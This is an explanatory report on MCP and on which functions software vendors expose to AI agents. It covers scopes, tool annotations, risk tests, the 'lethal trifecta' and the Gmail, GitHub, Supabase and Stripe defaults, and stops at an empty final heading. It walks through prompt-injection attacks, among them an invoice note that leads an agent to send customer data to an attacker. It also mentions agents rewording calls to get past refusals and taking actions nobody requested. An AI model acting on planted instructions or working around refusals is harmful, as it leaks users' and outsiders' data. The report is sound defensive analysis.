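# Which software functions vendors should expose to AI agents and which they should withhold

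## What does it mean to expose a function to an AI agent?

A vendor (a company that makes software) exposes a function to AI agents when it offers the function in a form they can find and call, and withholds it when it leaves the function out or refuses the call. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software functions itself. When a user tells an agent to clean up a customer database, for example, the agent may search the records, merge some and delete others while the user does something else. An agent can only do what software lets it do, so each vendor has to decide whether agents may delete records, make payments, send messages or export data in its product, and on what conditions.

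Most such offers go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting AI applications such as Claude or ChatGPT to outside systems. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's announcement of the current revision, dated 28 July 2026, developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Downloads are a loose measure of use because they include automated builds. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, provides a more useful figure in the same announcement, reporting that agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries its product receives each month. These queries only read data, but a growing share of the functions offered to agents change something.

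### Screen, API and tool list

An invoicing product might have a function that voids an invoice, which an accounts clerk uses through a screen. The clerk has to find the invoice first, the page shows the customer's name at the top, and the screen requires confirmation before the invoice is voided. Much of this protects the data, although the designers may have thought of it only as layout.

A program reaches the same function through an application programming interface (API), a set of documented commands that other software can send without using a page or box. A programmer reads the documentation, decides when to void an invoice, writes that decision into code and tests it. The programmer makes this decision before the program runs, and the program then applies it each time.

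An agent works from a list of tools, each of which is a function with a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the inputs it takes. The model receives this list while it is working and chooses which tool to use for a request. Nobody has specified in advance that "sort out the March duplicates" should lead to voiding invoices. The description therefore has to guide the model, as the page layout guides the clerk and the documentation guides the programmer.

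An agent's tools need not correspond one-to-one with the functions on the screen or in the API, and a single tool can expose many functions. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists a tool named `execute_sql` for BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. The examples in its description include deleting rows, dropping a table and dropping a whole dataset. A vendor that offers such a tool exposes everything the query language can do, within the permissions of the account the tool uses, so the number of tools is a poor guide to how much the vendor has exposed.

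### One call, step by step

MCP divides the work between a host and one or more servers. The host is the application the user works in; it runs the model and forwards the model's tool calls. The server is the program, often run by the vendor, that offers the tools. Inside the host, a small component called a client handles the connection to each server. With the invoicing product, a call runs as follows:

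1. The client asks the server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. The server returns their names, descriptions and inputs. Under the Model Context Protocol specification the list may depend on the caller's permissions, so a server can leave `void_invoice` out for a user who has no right to void invoices.
2. The host gives the model the list along with the user's request. The model picks `void_invoice` and fills in an invoice number.
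3. The host decides whether to forward the call. It can ask the user first, or block the call. If it goes ahead, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the inputs.
4. The server checks the caller's permission and the inputs, and voids the invoice.
5. The server returns a result, the host passes it to the model, and the model chooses its next step.

The specification places firmer duties on the server than on the host. In technical standards, "must" is binding, while "should" allows exceptions. Servers must validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls. Clients, which are part of the host, should ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and should show the inputs before sending them. The Model Context Protocol overview is stricter. It says that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool, but also that the protocol cannot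 enforce this. Practice varies a good deal, so a vendor that exposes a function cannot assume that the user was asked to approve a call.

The vendor also cannot use what its server received to check afterwards whether a call matched the user's request. The Model Context Protocol architecture keeps the full conversation with the host, for good privacy reasons, and gives each server only the information it needs. The invoicing server gets an invoice number and proof of permission, but not the message in which the user asked for something else.

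Refusals also work differently for agents. When a tool call fails, clients should pass the error back to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a travel tool rejects a departure date in the past and supplies today's date. Retrying is helpful for fixing a date, but an agent may also treat a deliberate refusal as an error to fix, so a vendor that wants to forbid an action needs a check that still blocks it when the agent rewords the call.

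A server can also respond to a call by asking the user a question, which the Model Context Protocol specification calls elicitation. The host shows the question, the user accepts, declines or dismisses it, and the client repeats the call with the response attached. Supabase, a database company, plans to use elicitation to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project before creating it, and to confirm a query that would delete data before running it.

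### Tokens and scopes

The proof of permission in step 4 is normally an access token, a string of characters that the client attaches to every request. MCP takes this method from OAuth, the standard behind the web pages where you allow an app to read your calendar. If a client sends a request without a token, the server rejects it and sends the client information on where to get one. The host opens a browser, the user approves, and an authorization server, which may be the vendor's own login system, issues the token. MCP's authorization rules require the server to check that each token is valid and meant only for that server.

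A token's scope is the set of actions and data it permits. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) gives examples in which a server first requests the scope `files:read`. When a client without write permission tries to change a file, the server rejects the attempt and returns the name of the missing scope, `files:write`. A client acting for a user should then request a new token with the larger scope and retry, but no more than a few times.

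Under the same rules, clients should request only the scopes they need, but scopes tend to accumulate because each new request combines those the client requested earlier with the ones it now lacks. An agent that started by reading files can end up with a token that also lets it write them, long after the one change that required write access. A scope like `files:write` is also broad. Unless the vendor divides it into narrower scopes, it covers both saving a draft and overwriting the year's accounts. Authorization is also optional in MCP. A server that runs on the user's own computer is supposed to take its credentials from that computer's environment instead, which may contain keys that grant far more access than the task requires.

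### How an agent differs from a script and from a person

OAuth records the user's consent once, when the user grants the token. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now oversees MCP, notes that the agent may act hundreds of calls later, in ways the user did not foresee.

That gap matters less with a script, which carries out the steps its programmer wrote. A programmer who has tested those steps has a fair idea of what they will do. An agent has to interpret its task. If a user tells it to "clear out the old invoices", the agent must decide what counts as old and whether to archive or delete them. Each guess affects later steps, so a series of individually plausible steps can lead the agent to do something the user would have refused if asked at the start. The same request may also produce a different sequence of calls the next day, so the vendor cannot test every sequence beforehand.

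People also misinterpret tasks, but a clerk who misunderstands an instruction voids invoices one at a time and may notice that the customers' names look odd. An agent can make hundreds of calls before anyone looks. It also may not distinguish a production system, which is live and has real customers in it, from a test copy. Staff know which one they are using from a coloured banner, a separate login, or their memory of what they sat down to do, but in a tool call the only difference may be one word in the database's name.

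### Prompt injection

An attacker can also make an agent go wrong. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This works because language models act on instructions they find in text and cannot reliably tell the user's from an attacker's. In a post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers cite a demonstration in which researchers planted the text in the description of a Google Calendar event. The attack also relied on a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine.

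The attacker in such a case needs no password or access to the vendor's systems. The agent already holds the user's token, so the call the planted text triggers arrives with a valid token and the right scope, and the server cannot distinguish it from a call the user wanted. Scopes still limit the damage, because a read-only token cannot be used to delete anything.

### Annotations

A host needs some information about what a tool does before forwarding a call to it. Since March 2025, servers have been able to describe a tool's behaviour with labels called annotations, four of which are either true or false.

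| Annotation | What "true" means | Default if the server leaves it out | What a host might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy or overwrite, not only add | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same inputs has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
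| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems or people | true | Treat what comes back as possibly hostile |

By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may change or destroy data, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches the outside world. Many servers still ship without annotations, and hosts differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The protocol does not check that annotations are true, so a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files with it. When the maintainers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the maintainers made every annotation a hint. Clients must distrust annotations unless they come from a trusted server, and each client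 decides how much weight to give them. The guidance for programmers in Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* is closer to Hosmer's view. It states that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server. The maintainers found that in practice most clients treat a server, and therefore its annotations, as trusted once a user installs it.

Even accurate labels can miss risks. A tool that exports every customer's address can be correctly labeled read-only, and a host that skips confirmation for read-only tools will allow the export. A vendor could also defend labeling a payment tool non-destructive, because a payment adds an entry to a ledger without destroying existing ones. When the maintainers wrote their post, five proposals for further annotations or related features were open, including one on data sensitivity, which GitHub and OpenAI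 staff wrote after running into gaps in the existing annotations.

### Who can withhold a function

Five parties stand between an agent and a function, and each of them can stop a call:

- The vendor can leave the function off its server, list it only for callers with a certain scope, or refuse particular calls.
- A directory, the reviewed catalogue of tools that a platform such as Claude or ChatGPT offers its users, can turn a server away.
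- The host can hide a tool from the model, hold a call until the user approves it, or block it.
- The customer's administrator, at a company that uses the software, can decide which AI applications reach which servers on behalf of which employees. Descope, a firm that sells login software, notes that the July 2026 revision makes this an official extension of MCP, run through the company's own identity system. The revision also puts the tool's name in the header of each request sent over the web, so a company's network gateway can block a single tool without reading the rest of the message.
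- The user can refuse a scope, decline a call or disconnect the server. GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers a read-only mode, and about 17% of users have turned it on.

The host, the administrator, the user and the vendor each have different information. The host has the conversation, but its only information about the function is a description and some labels that the server's operator wrote. The administrator knows which data the company must not lose, but has to set the rules before anyone has given the agent a task. The user knows the purpose of the task but often isn't watching. The vendor sees only the single call, but it knows exactly what the function does and is the only one that can change it, for instance by making a deletion reversible before any agent calls it.

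## What makes a function dangerous for an agent to call?

A function is dangerous for an agent to call if a mistaken or manipulated call can do serious, irreparable harm before anyone stops it. The vendor can judge much of this without knowing which agent will call the function or why.

Suppose an invoicing service has eight functions: read invoice, search customers, draft invoice, send invoice, refund, delete customer, export all customers, and create access key. An access key is a password for programs, and anyone who has it can get into the account. The vendor can use six tests to help decide which functions an agent should be able to call.

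### Six tests

The most important test is whether anyone can undo the effect. If an agent drafts a wrong invoice, the user can delete it, but once the agent sends it, the customer may already have read it and the business can only follow up with a correction. Deleting a customer record can be undone only if the vendor keeps a recoverable copy for a while. Accurate annotations can also miss this risk, because sending a message destroys no data but can't be undone.

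The vendor should also ask how much a single call can affect, which depends on the inputs as well as the function. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), a study of small AI models that hand some of their steps to larger ones, sorts tool calls into four risk tiers and rates each call together with its inputs. Deleting a few records selected by a filter can therefore fall into a different tier from deleting all of them with the same tool. A vendor can limit the damage from a mistaken call by designing "delete customer" to accept one customer number rather than a list, so that the call deletes one customer instead of possibly all of them.

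Leaving this to the agent's judgement would be risky. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) took 157 records of agents at work, changed one feature of the situation at a time, and had 20 AI models choose the next action. Rates of unsafe actions were particularly high when the change increased the number of people an action affected, for example from one recipient to all employees, or removed a step at which someone could have reviewed the action. Without the review step, models acted unsafely in 52.3% of the cases they had previously handled safely. The study deliberately used risky moments, so the rates in ordinary work are presumably much lower.

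Some functions, such as sending an invoice or refunding a payment, affect people outside the account. A vendor can restore its own database afterwards, but it can't remove an email from a customer's inbox. *Do I Need the Cloud?* puts an unsent draft and a private calendar entry in a low tier, and an email to an outsider one tier higher. It also puts rescheduling a meeting in the higher tier if the attendees receive a notice. Vendors can easily overlook such side effects. For example, "delete customer" also affects outsiders if the invoicing service automatically emails the customer about the deletion.

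A function that only reads can do harm through the data it returns. Once an agent reads a customer's bank details, they become part of the model's input, and the agent may copy them into a summary, a support ticket or an email. The harm depends on whose data it is. Shang and colleagues contrast operational logs with protected health records. An invoicing service could easily hold health data that nobody planned for, since a clinic's invoices name patients and their treatments.

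Functions that change permissions or issue keys need a separate test because their effects outlast the task. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, the US standards agency's summary of a workshop with about 140 experts, lists lingering and compounding effects among the things to ask about a tool. A key that an agent creates on Monday still works on Friday, after the user has forgotten about it. Revoking the key doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. Inviting a new user or switching off a security alert creates the same kind of problem.

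The last test is how wide a range of inputs the function accepts. The tool `create_purchase_order`, an example from IBM's guidance for developers, takes a supplier, a list of items and an amount. Another tool might run any SQL (the language for querying and changing databases) that the agent writes. The vendor can apply the other tests to `create_purchase_order` before any agent calls it, but not to the SQL tool, because one query may count the invoices and the next may delete them.

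The table applies the tests to the invoicing service's eight functions, listed roughly from least to most dangerous. It leaves out input width because all eight take fairly narrow inputs.

| Function | Can someone undo it? | What one call touches | Reaches outsiders? | Returns sensitive data? | Changes access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft invoice | Yes | One draft | No | No | No |
| Read invoice | Nothing to undo | One invoice | No | Some | No |
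| Search customers | Nothing to undo | One page of results | No | Yes | No |
| Send invoice | No, only correct it | One customer | Yes | No | No |
| Refund | Only if the customer pays again | One payment | Yes | No | No |
| Delete customer | Only if the vendor keeps a copy | One customer's whole history | Perhaps, by automatic email | No | No |
| Export all customers | Not once the file has left | Every customer | Not by itself | Yes | No |
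| Create access key | The key, but not its use | Whatever the key permits | Not by itself | Yes, the key | Yes |

The ranking is fairly clear at the top and bottom of the table but debatable in the middle. For example, a business with three large customers might worry more about a wrong invoice than a wrong refund.

### The lethal trifecta

The table treats each function as if the agent had no others, but an agent combines tools, and a combination can be dangerous when every tool in it looks acceptable. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the best-known case. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data:

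- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

An attacker can make an agent leak private data only if the agent can read the data, see text the attacker wrote, and send information out. Without the attacker's text, nothing prompts the agent to leak the data, and without a way to send information out, it can't.

The invoicing service supplies all three through the functions in the upper half of the table. Suppose customers can add a note to an order and the note appears on the invoice. An attacker places an order and writes instructions for an AI agent in the note. The agent reads the invoice and, as instructed, searches for other customers and sends the attacker an invoice with those customers' details in the message. Withholding the bottom three functions would not prevent this theft.

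Ways of sending data out are also hard to list in full. Willison points out that loading an image from a web address can send stolen data in the request, and so can a link that the user clicks. When researchers reported such vulnerabilities in finished products, vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route the data took. This fails once users combine tools from different companies, which MCP encourages, because no single vendor controls every route. Willison is also sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks. An attacker can keep rewording the text until one version gets through.

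*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 MCP tools and confirmed by running them that 1,062 had at least one of the three capabilities. Of these, 1,043 had exactly one, and only two had all three. A reviewer who rejected only tools with all three would therefore have passed nearly everything. The researchers then built ten chains of three tools and tried each chain ten times with confirmations switched off. Nine of the chains leaked data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. Nine chains combined tools from different servers, but one took all its tools from a single server for Microsoft 365 mail, so one server can supply a working set.

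The result also depended heavily on the AI model. In a further test with one chain and three fixed attack texts, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in 53 of 75. All three models date from 2025, and an attacker who adapted the text to the model might succeed more often. The vendor also doesn't choose which model calls its tools.

The Model Context Protocol maintainers conclude that risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. Whether a tool that searches emails is dangerous depends on what other tools the agent has. The host can check this and could, for instance, block tools that contact outside systems once the agent has read private data. A vendor, which sees only its own server, can check whether its tools supply all three capabilities. If they supply only one or two, the vendor should assume that another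 server in the session supplies the rest.

Functions can combine badly even without an attacker. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* lists "insecure tool chaining" as a risk for any agent that works without approval, and counts unpredictable combinations as part of that risk.

### Small calls that add up

Repeating a harmless call can also have the effect of a dangerous one. If "search customers" returns 20 customers at a time, an agent can collect 10,000 customers in 500 searches. Withholding "export all customers" therefore slows the export but doesn't prevent it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes a version of this threat in which each piece of data is innocuous and only the collection is sensitive. Such leaks are hard to detect because each operation looks legitimate and only the pattern of calls is suspicious. Vendors therefore need to limit the total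 an agent can retrieve as well as the amount each call returns.

Adding up the danger scores of an agent's tools can give a misleading total, as *Recursive Governance* (2026) shows. It gives tools weights from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible actions such as wire transfers. If these were simply added, an agent with forty tools that read internal data would score 20 and an agent with one wire-transfer tool would score 5, so the agent that can only read would look four times as dangerous. The framework instead uses a bounded score based on the number of tools and their severity. Such a score also has to account for which tools work together, since the trifecta needs only three.

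### General executors

A general executor is a tool that runs whatever command or query the agent gives it. BigQuery's `execute_sql` and command lines are examples, and a tool for operating a web browser is nearly one.

Suppose the invoicing vendor withholds "delete customer", "export all customers" and "create access key", but adds a SQL tool because users want custom reports. An agent can still delete a customer or export all of them by running SQL. If the service keeps its user permissions in the same database, the agent can also give someone access by changing a row. The SQL tool bypasses rules in the code of the other functions too, such as a rule that a refund can't exceed the original payment.

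The vendor can still limit a SQL tool through the permissions of its database account. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the security non-profit OWASP, uses the example of an agent that recommends products. The agent needs to read the products table, so its account should have permission to read that table and nothing else. With that restriction, the SQL tool is no longer very general. A read-only account with access to every table is a weaker fix, since the agent can't delete anything but can still export everything.

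OWASP's main advice is to avoid open-ended tools where possible. An agent that needs to save its output to a file should get a tool that writes files rather than a command line, which would also let it do anything else the machine allows. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app programmers, similarly recommends tools that do one specific thing.

General-purpose tools are harder to control than tools with a single purpose, and their share of downloads is growing. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, classified 177,436 public MCP tools and found that general-purpose ones made up 14.3% of tools but 45.4% of downloads. Their share of downloads rose from 41% to 50% between November 2024 and February 2026. These figures mostly reflect programmers installing tools on their own machines and exclude servers that vendors host themselves, so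 business use may differ. Stein's explanation of why general-purpose tools are harder to control applies to both groups. A tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and a clear risk, so a company can decide whether to permit or block it. A browser tool can download either a file the user needs or malware, so someone has to check each use.

### Tools that match business actions

One way to address the problem of general tools is to give agents tools that match what a business does. IBM contrasts `create_purchase_order` with `odata_create`, a generic tool that creates any type of record from the data the agent supplies. An agent using `odata_create` has to work out which records make up an order and which combinations are valid. For `create_purchase_order`, the vendor writes those rules into code once, and the server rejects any order that breaks them. Logs of calls to the specific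 tool are also easier to audit because each entry describes a business event.

In *Designing an MCP Server for AI Agents*, Kaleb Pomeroy (2026) reaches a similar view based on usability. Pomeroy works on BloodHound, a security product, and at first expected to turn each of its API commands into a tool. When the team watched an agent work, they found that it had plenty of tools but little idea which one to use. They cut the list to a couple of calls, then added tools back when the agent got stuck on a real investigation. Pomeroy reports better answers but gives no measurements. Still, the case suggests that a vendor can remove functions without making its product worse for agents, at least if it watches what they need.

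A tool that matches a business action can still be unsafe. "Refund" and "export all customers" are both business actions with narrow inputs. Narrow inputs make a tool predictable, but the vendor still has to judge whether its effects are acceptable.

The size of a tool also matters. Salesforce's *Best Practices* warns against tools so small that they only work when called in a fixed order that the agent doesn't know. It also warns against tools that bundle too much, such as one that creates a sales lead, scores it and assigns it to a salesperson in a single call. Neither the agent nor the user can step in between the stages of such a call, and the user's single approval covers all of them.

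A fixed set of tools also can't answer every question. BloodHound's developers kept a tool for free-form database queries for this reason, but they made it read-only, limited it, and steered the agent to other tools first. Salesforce offers a more restricted option for recurring questions, in which an administrator writes a query in advance, fixing which records and fields it returns, and the agent can run only that query. If a vendor provides neither, users who need an unusual report may turn to a general tool from someone else.

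### What a call is worth

A vendor can bring the benefit and the danger of a call together in a simple formula:

Net value per call = v − p(1 − r)L

Here v is the benefit of a call that goes right, p is the chance that the user did not intend the call, r is the chance that someone stops or undoes an unintended call, and L is the loss if no one does.

In an invented example, having an agent call "delete customer" saves the user $2 of work, but one call in a thousand is unintended, and losing the wrong customer's records costs $50,000. If nobody can stop or undo the deletion, r is 0 and the expected loss is 0.001 × $50,000 = $50, so each call is worth $2 − $50 = −$48. If the user or the vendor catches or reverses 98% of unintended deletions (r = 0.98), the expected loss falls to $1 and each call is worth $1. The function breaks even when r is 0.96.

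The vendor could also change the other terms. Without an undo, the function would break even if the vendor capped the loss at $2,000 or if the chance of an unintended call fell to one in 25,000. Which change is practical depends on the function. An undo period raises r for deletions, but for "export all customers" r is close to zero once the file has left the account, so the vendor has to reduce the amount of data or the chance of a mistake. By the same formula, withholding the function when r is 0.98 costs users $1 for every call they would have made.

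The biggest weakness of the formula is that nobody knows p. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) measured how often coding agents take actions that nobody asked for during harmless tasks, with no attacker involved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, summarises the results of about 7,500 runs. Removing the sentence that stated what the agent was allowed to do raised the rate for Anthropic's Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%. These are rates per task in scenarios built to tempt the agent, so a vendor can't use either figure as p. But if one sentence in the user's request makes that much difference, a vendor that never sees the request can't estimate p with any precision.

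Incident records don't provide the number either. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, security specialists put prompt injection first in OWASP's August 2026 ranking, although it would miss the top ten if only recorded incidents counted. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to block such attacks, so few clear cases reach a public database.

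Attackers also raise p deliberately. If planted text makes one deletion in twenty unintended, p is 0.05 and the value of a call drops from +$1 back to −$48, even if 98% of the mistakes are caught. Attackers may also lower r, for example by having the agent empty the trash after deleting the records. An average over months without attacks is a poor guide to the value of a call during one.

Finally, the formula uses averages, which can hide a ruinous loss. A customer whose agent makes 1,000 deletions a year, each worth $1 on average, gains an average of $1,000 but has about a 2% chance each year of losing $50,000. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, lets the assessor replace the average with a measure of the worst outcomes. In this customer's worst 2% of years, the loss is $50,000 or more, which a small company may not survive, though a large one can absorb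 it.

Insurance is the usual way to cover rare, large losses, but it works best when customers' losses are independent. As Stein notes, many agents run on the same few AI models, so a fault in one model reaches every agent built on it. An insurer that covered a thousand of the vendor's customers might have to pay many of them in the same week, so it might refuse to cover them or charge more than the $1 a call the function earns.

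## Which functions do vendors and agent platforms expose or forbid today?

Most published MCP tools only read or analyse data, but programmers now mostly download tools that change something. Stein, whose survey supplied the figures on general-purpose tools, sorted the same 177,436 tools by their direct effect. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools made up 36% of the published tools, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

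### How far the download figures go

Stein gathered 73,338 candidate servers from GitHub and from Smithery, a catalogue of MCP servers, and kept 19,388 working entries with clearly described tools. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 then classified each tool. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's choice among the three groups 81% of the time. Many labels are therefore debatable, but random errors of this size wouldn't produce a rise from 27% to 65%.

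The measure of use is weaker. Stein took monthly download counts from npm and PyPI, two public libraries from which programmers install software, and could match them to 3,854 of the servers. These counts measure installations rather than calls, and the study treats each download as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has nine tools that list files and one that deletes them, each download adds nine perception uses and one action use, even if the agent only deletes files. The counts also leave out the ready-made connections in chatbots. Stein warns that the counts may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

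The rise is also poor evidence that vendors are opening up more of their own functions, though it is good evidence that programmers are equipping agents to act. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, so the trend comes from programmers installing different servers, mainly ones that operate a web browser or a whole computer, and not from servers adding actions over time. Among servers published by registered companies, the action share of downloads rose even more steeply, from 21% to 71%, but Stein attributes most of that to the same kind of tool, such as Microsoft's Playwright server for controlling a browser. An agent can void an invoice through a browser tool without the invoicing vendor having exposed any functions to agents.

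To estimate the stakes of each tool, Stein matched it to an occupation and used a US government survey in which workers rate how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's finances. Because the rating applies to the whole occupation, a tool that tidies a trader's spreadsheet scores as high as one that places trades. Most action tools belong to medium-stakes occupations, such as computer administration. Finance is a partial exception, because high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the general pattern predicts. In medicine, by contrast, Stein found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions.

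The number of public servers able to make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of public tools grew about 36-fold over the same months, so payments did not grow unusually fast. Payment servers ended up at around 8% of the servers in the study.

### Missing labels

A host relies on annotations to treat payments or deletions differently from searches, but about half of the tools in the official MCP registry have none. The registry is an open catalogue where anyone can publish a server. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers at random from those that users install on their own machines and tried to start each one without repairing it. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had none, so surveys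 of popular servers overstate how common annotations are.

A single publisher makes remote servers as a group look better annotated than they otherwise would. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, requested the tool lists of every remote server in the registry and received 98,291 tools, of which 26.0% lacked annotations. The publisher had contributed 45% of those tools and filled in all four hints on every one. Without its tools, the share lacking annotations was 47.2%. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a much lower annotation rate in a smaller sample, where only 325 of 1,856 tools used the annotations field.

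Developers mostly label all of their tools or none of them. Of the servers Afsar tested, 72 labelled every tool, 122 labelled none, and no server labelled only some. A host therefore can't infer anything about a tool from a missing label, because it reflects the developer's general practice.

This makes the protocol's cautious defaults hard to use in practice. A host that follows them has to treat an unlabelled tool as destructive. Trofimov and Novikov found that developers declare only 3.1% of tools destructive, so this host would warn users about roughly eight unlabelled tools for every one declared destructive. Most of those warnings would presumably be about harmless tools. A host that ignores the defaults to spare users these warnings would let an unlabelled deletion tool run without one.

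Even complete labels would leave out whether and how a call can be undone, which vendors need to communicate. None of the four hints covers this, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, so a tool that moves a record to the trash can carry the same annotations as one that erases it permanently.

Labels and descriptions also go out of date. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the registry's entries for 21,643 servers and compared successive versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. In 40.6% of these, the publisher changed a description or a destination while every identifier stayed the same. In 370 cases, the server's web address moved to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so a publisher can add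 a deletion tool without leaving a trace there.

### What Google's Gmail server leaves out

In mid-2026, Google's *MCP Reference* listed ten tools for Gmail. Google withheld the two functions that most people would worry about first, sending and deleting email. Four of the tools read data by searching threads, fetching a thread, listing drafts or listing labels. One creates a draft, one creates a label, and the other four add or remove labels on a message or thread.

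With this list, an agent can draft a reply but can't send it, so the user has to open Gmail and press send. This confirmation step doesn't depend on the host, because sending happens in Google's own product. The user also sees the whole message and the recipient's address, which a confirmation box in another application may not show.

The server has no delete tool, but an agent could still start a deletion by labelling a thread. According to the same reference, agents can apply Gmail's built-in labels by name, including `TRASH`. Gmail erases messages after 30 days in the trash, so the deletion would go through unless the user noticed in time. According to the thread tool's description, a label also affects messages that arrive in the thread later. Taken literally, this means that future replies would go to the trash too. A reviewer who checked only the names of the ten tools would conclude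 that the server couldn't remove anything.

The list has since changed. On 24 November 2026, *Simplifying agent access while keeping organizations in control* (Google, 2026) announced the general release of Google's servers for Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks, with built-in user confirmations, audit logs and administrator controls. Three days later, *Google documents seven new Gmail MCP operations* (Kowalski, 2026) reported that Google's documentation now covered sending, replying, forwarding and four other mailbox tools.

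But some documented tools aren't open to every agent. Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, compared the servers with Google's older programming interfaces and found that, as of 26 November, sending, replying, forwarding and editing a draft all required "partner access". Google hadn't explained who qualifies. Any agent could use the trash and spam functions. An independent developer's agent could therefore put an email in the trash but couldn't edit a draft it had written. If the user asked for a change, the agent had to create a second draft and leave the first one in place.

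Anthropic's connector for Claude advertises the missing functions, including sending email and moving or trashing Drive files. So two agents with the same permission from the same user can have different powers because different companies made them. A reasonable security argument for this is that Google can't see the conversation in which a user asked for an email, but a partner agreement could let Google dictate how the partner's application confirms the request. If that is the purpose, though, Google could publish its conditions and offer the functions to any developer who meets them.

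Google's list of withheld functions reflects commercial motives at least as clearly as concerns about danger. According to Smith, Google's new terms require AI agents to reach Workspace through Google's own MCP servers from 1 February 2027. After that, a developer whose agent sends email through the older interface will be breaking the terms. The terms also forbid using Workspace data to train models or build a competing product, and they let Google set a 30-day limit on how long developers keep memory indexes built from the data. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that the controls could make it harder to build agents.

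Withholding "send email" closes only one way for data to leave a Google account. An agent can still send messages through Google's Chat server, and these reach other people just as emails do. Google may regard Chat as safer because most of its messages go to colleagues. But Chat matters for the lethal trifecta, because an agent connected to both the email and Chat servers can read an attacker's email, search the mailbox and pass on what it finds through Chat, if the attacker can get into the conversation. Agents can also delete events through the Calendar server, and Smith found that the Tasks server offers full control, including deletion.

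### Defaults elsewhere

Other vendors rely more on settings that the customer can change. According to its 2025 documentation, GitHub sorts its tools into groups and by default switches on only the basic ones, such as those for code repositories, issues and proposed changes. Users must enable other groups before an agent can run automated builds or handle security alerts. A read-only mode, which is off by default, removes every tool that can write, even one the user has requested by name.

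Supabase takes a similar approach to a riskier product. Its main tool runs SQL, and according to its 2025 documentation, the default connection could read and change data. One setting runs queries under a read-only database account, and another limits the agent to one project. Supabase also advised customers not to connect an agent to live customer data. The server offered no tool for deleting a project, but an agent with the default settings could use SQL to delete all the tables inside one.

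Stripe, which processes payments for businesses, controls an agent's access mainly through the key the customer creates for it. For example, a customer can create a restricted key that lets the agent read invoices but not issue refunds. In 2025 Stripe's server had tools for refunding a payment and cancelling a subscription but none for paying money out to a bank account. This is sensible because a refund returns to whoever made the original payment, so an attacker usually can't redirect it, whereas a payout could go anywhere the attacker chose.

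| Server | Open by default | Open on a condition | No tool for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail, November 2026 | Search, read, draft, label, trash | Send, reply, forward, edit a draft: Google's partners only | Filters, settings |
| Google Drive, November 2026 | Search, read, create, copy, upload a new version | Move, trash: available in Anthropic's connector | Manage shared drives |
| GitHub, 2025 | Read and change code, issues and proposed changes | Builds, security alerts: user enables the group | Delete a repository |
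| Supabase, 2025 | Run any SQL, change the database's structure | File storage: user enables the group | Delete a project |
| Stripe, 2025 | What the customer's key permits | Refunds, cancellations: key must allow them | Pay out to a bank account |

The last column is the least reliable guide to what an agent can do, as Gmail's trash label and Supabase's SQL tool show. The conditions also differ more than they appear to in the table. Google decides which companies may send email, and users can't override it. GitHub users have to find a setting to restrict the agent, so the restriction mainly protects users who were already careful.

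In Salesforce, an administrator writes the agent's queries in advance, so someone who knows the company's data decides what data the agent can query. This takes more work before the agent can do anything useful, but the administrator can see which fields are sensitive, and a user in a hurry can't undo the decision with one click.

### What the directories accept

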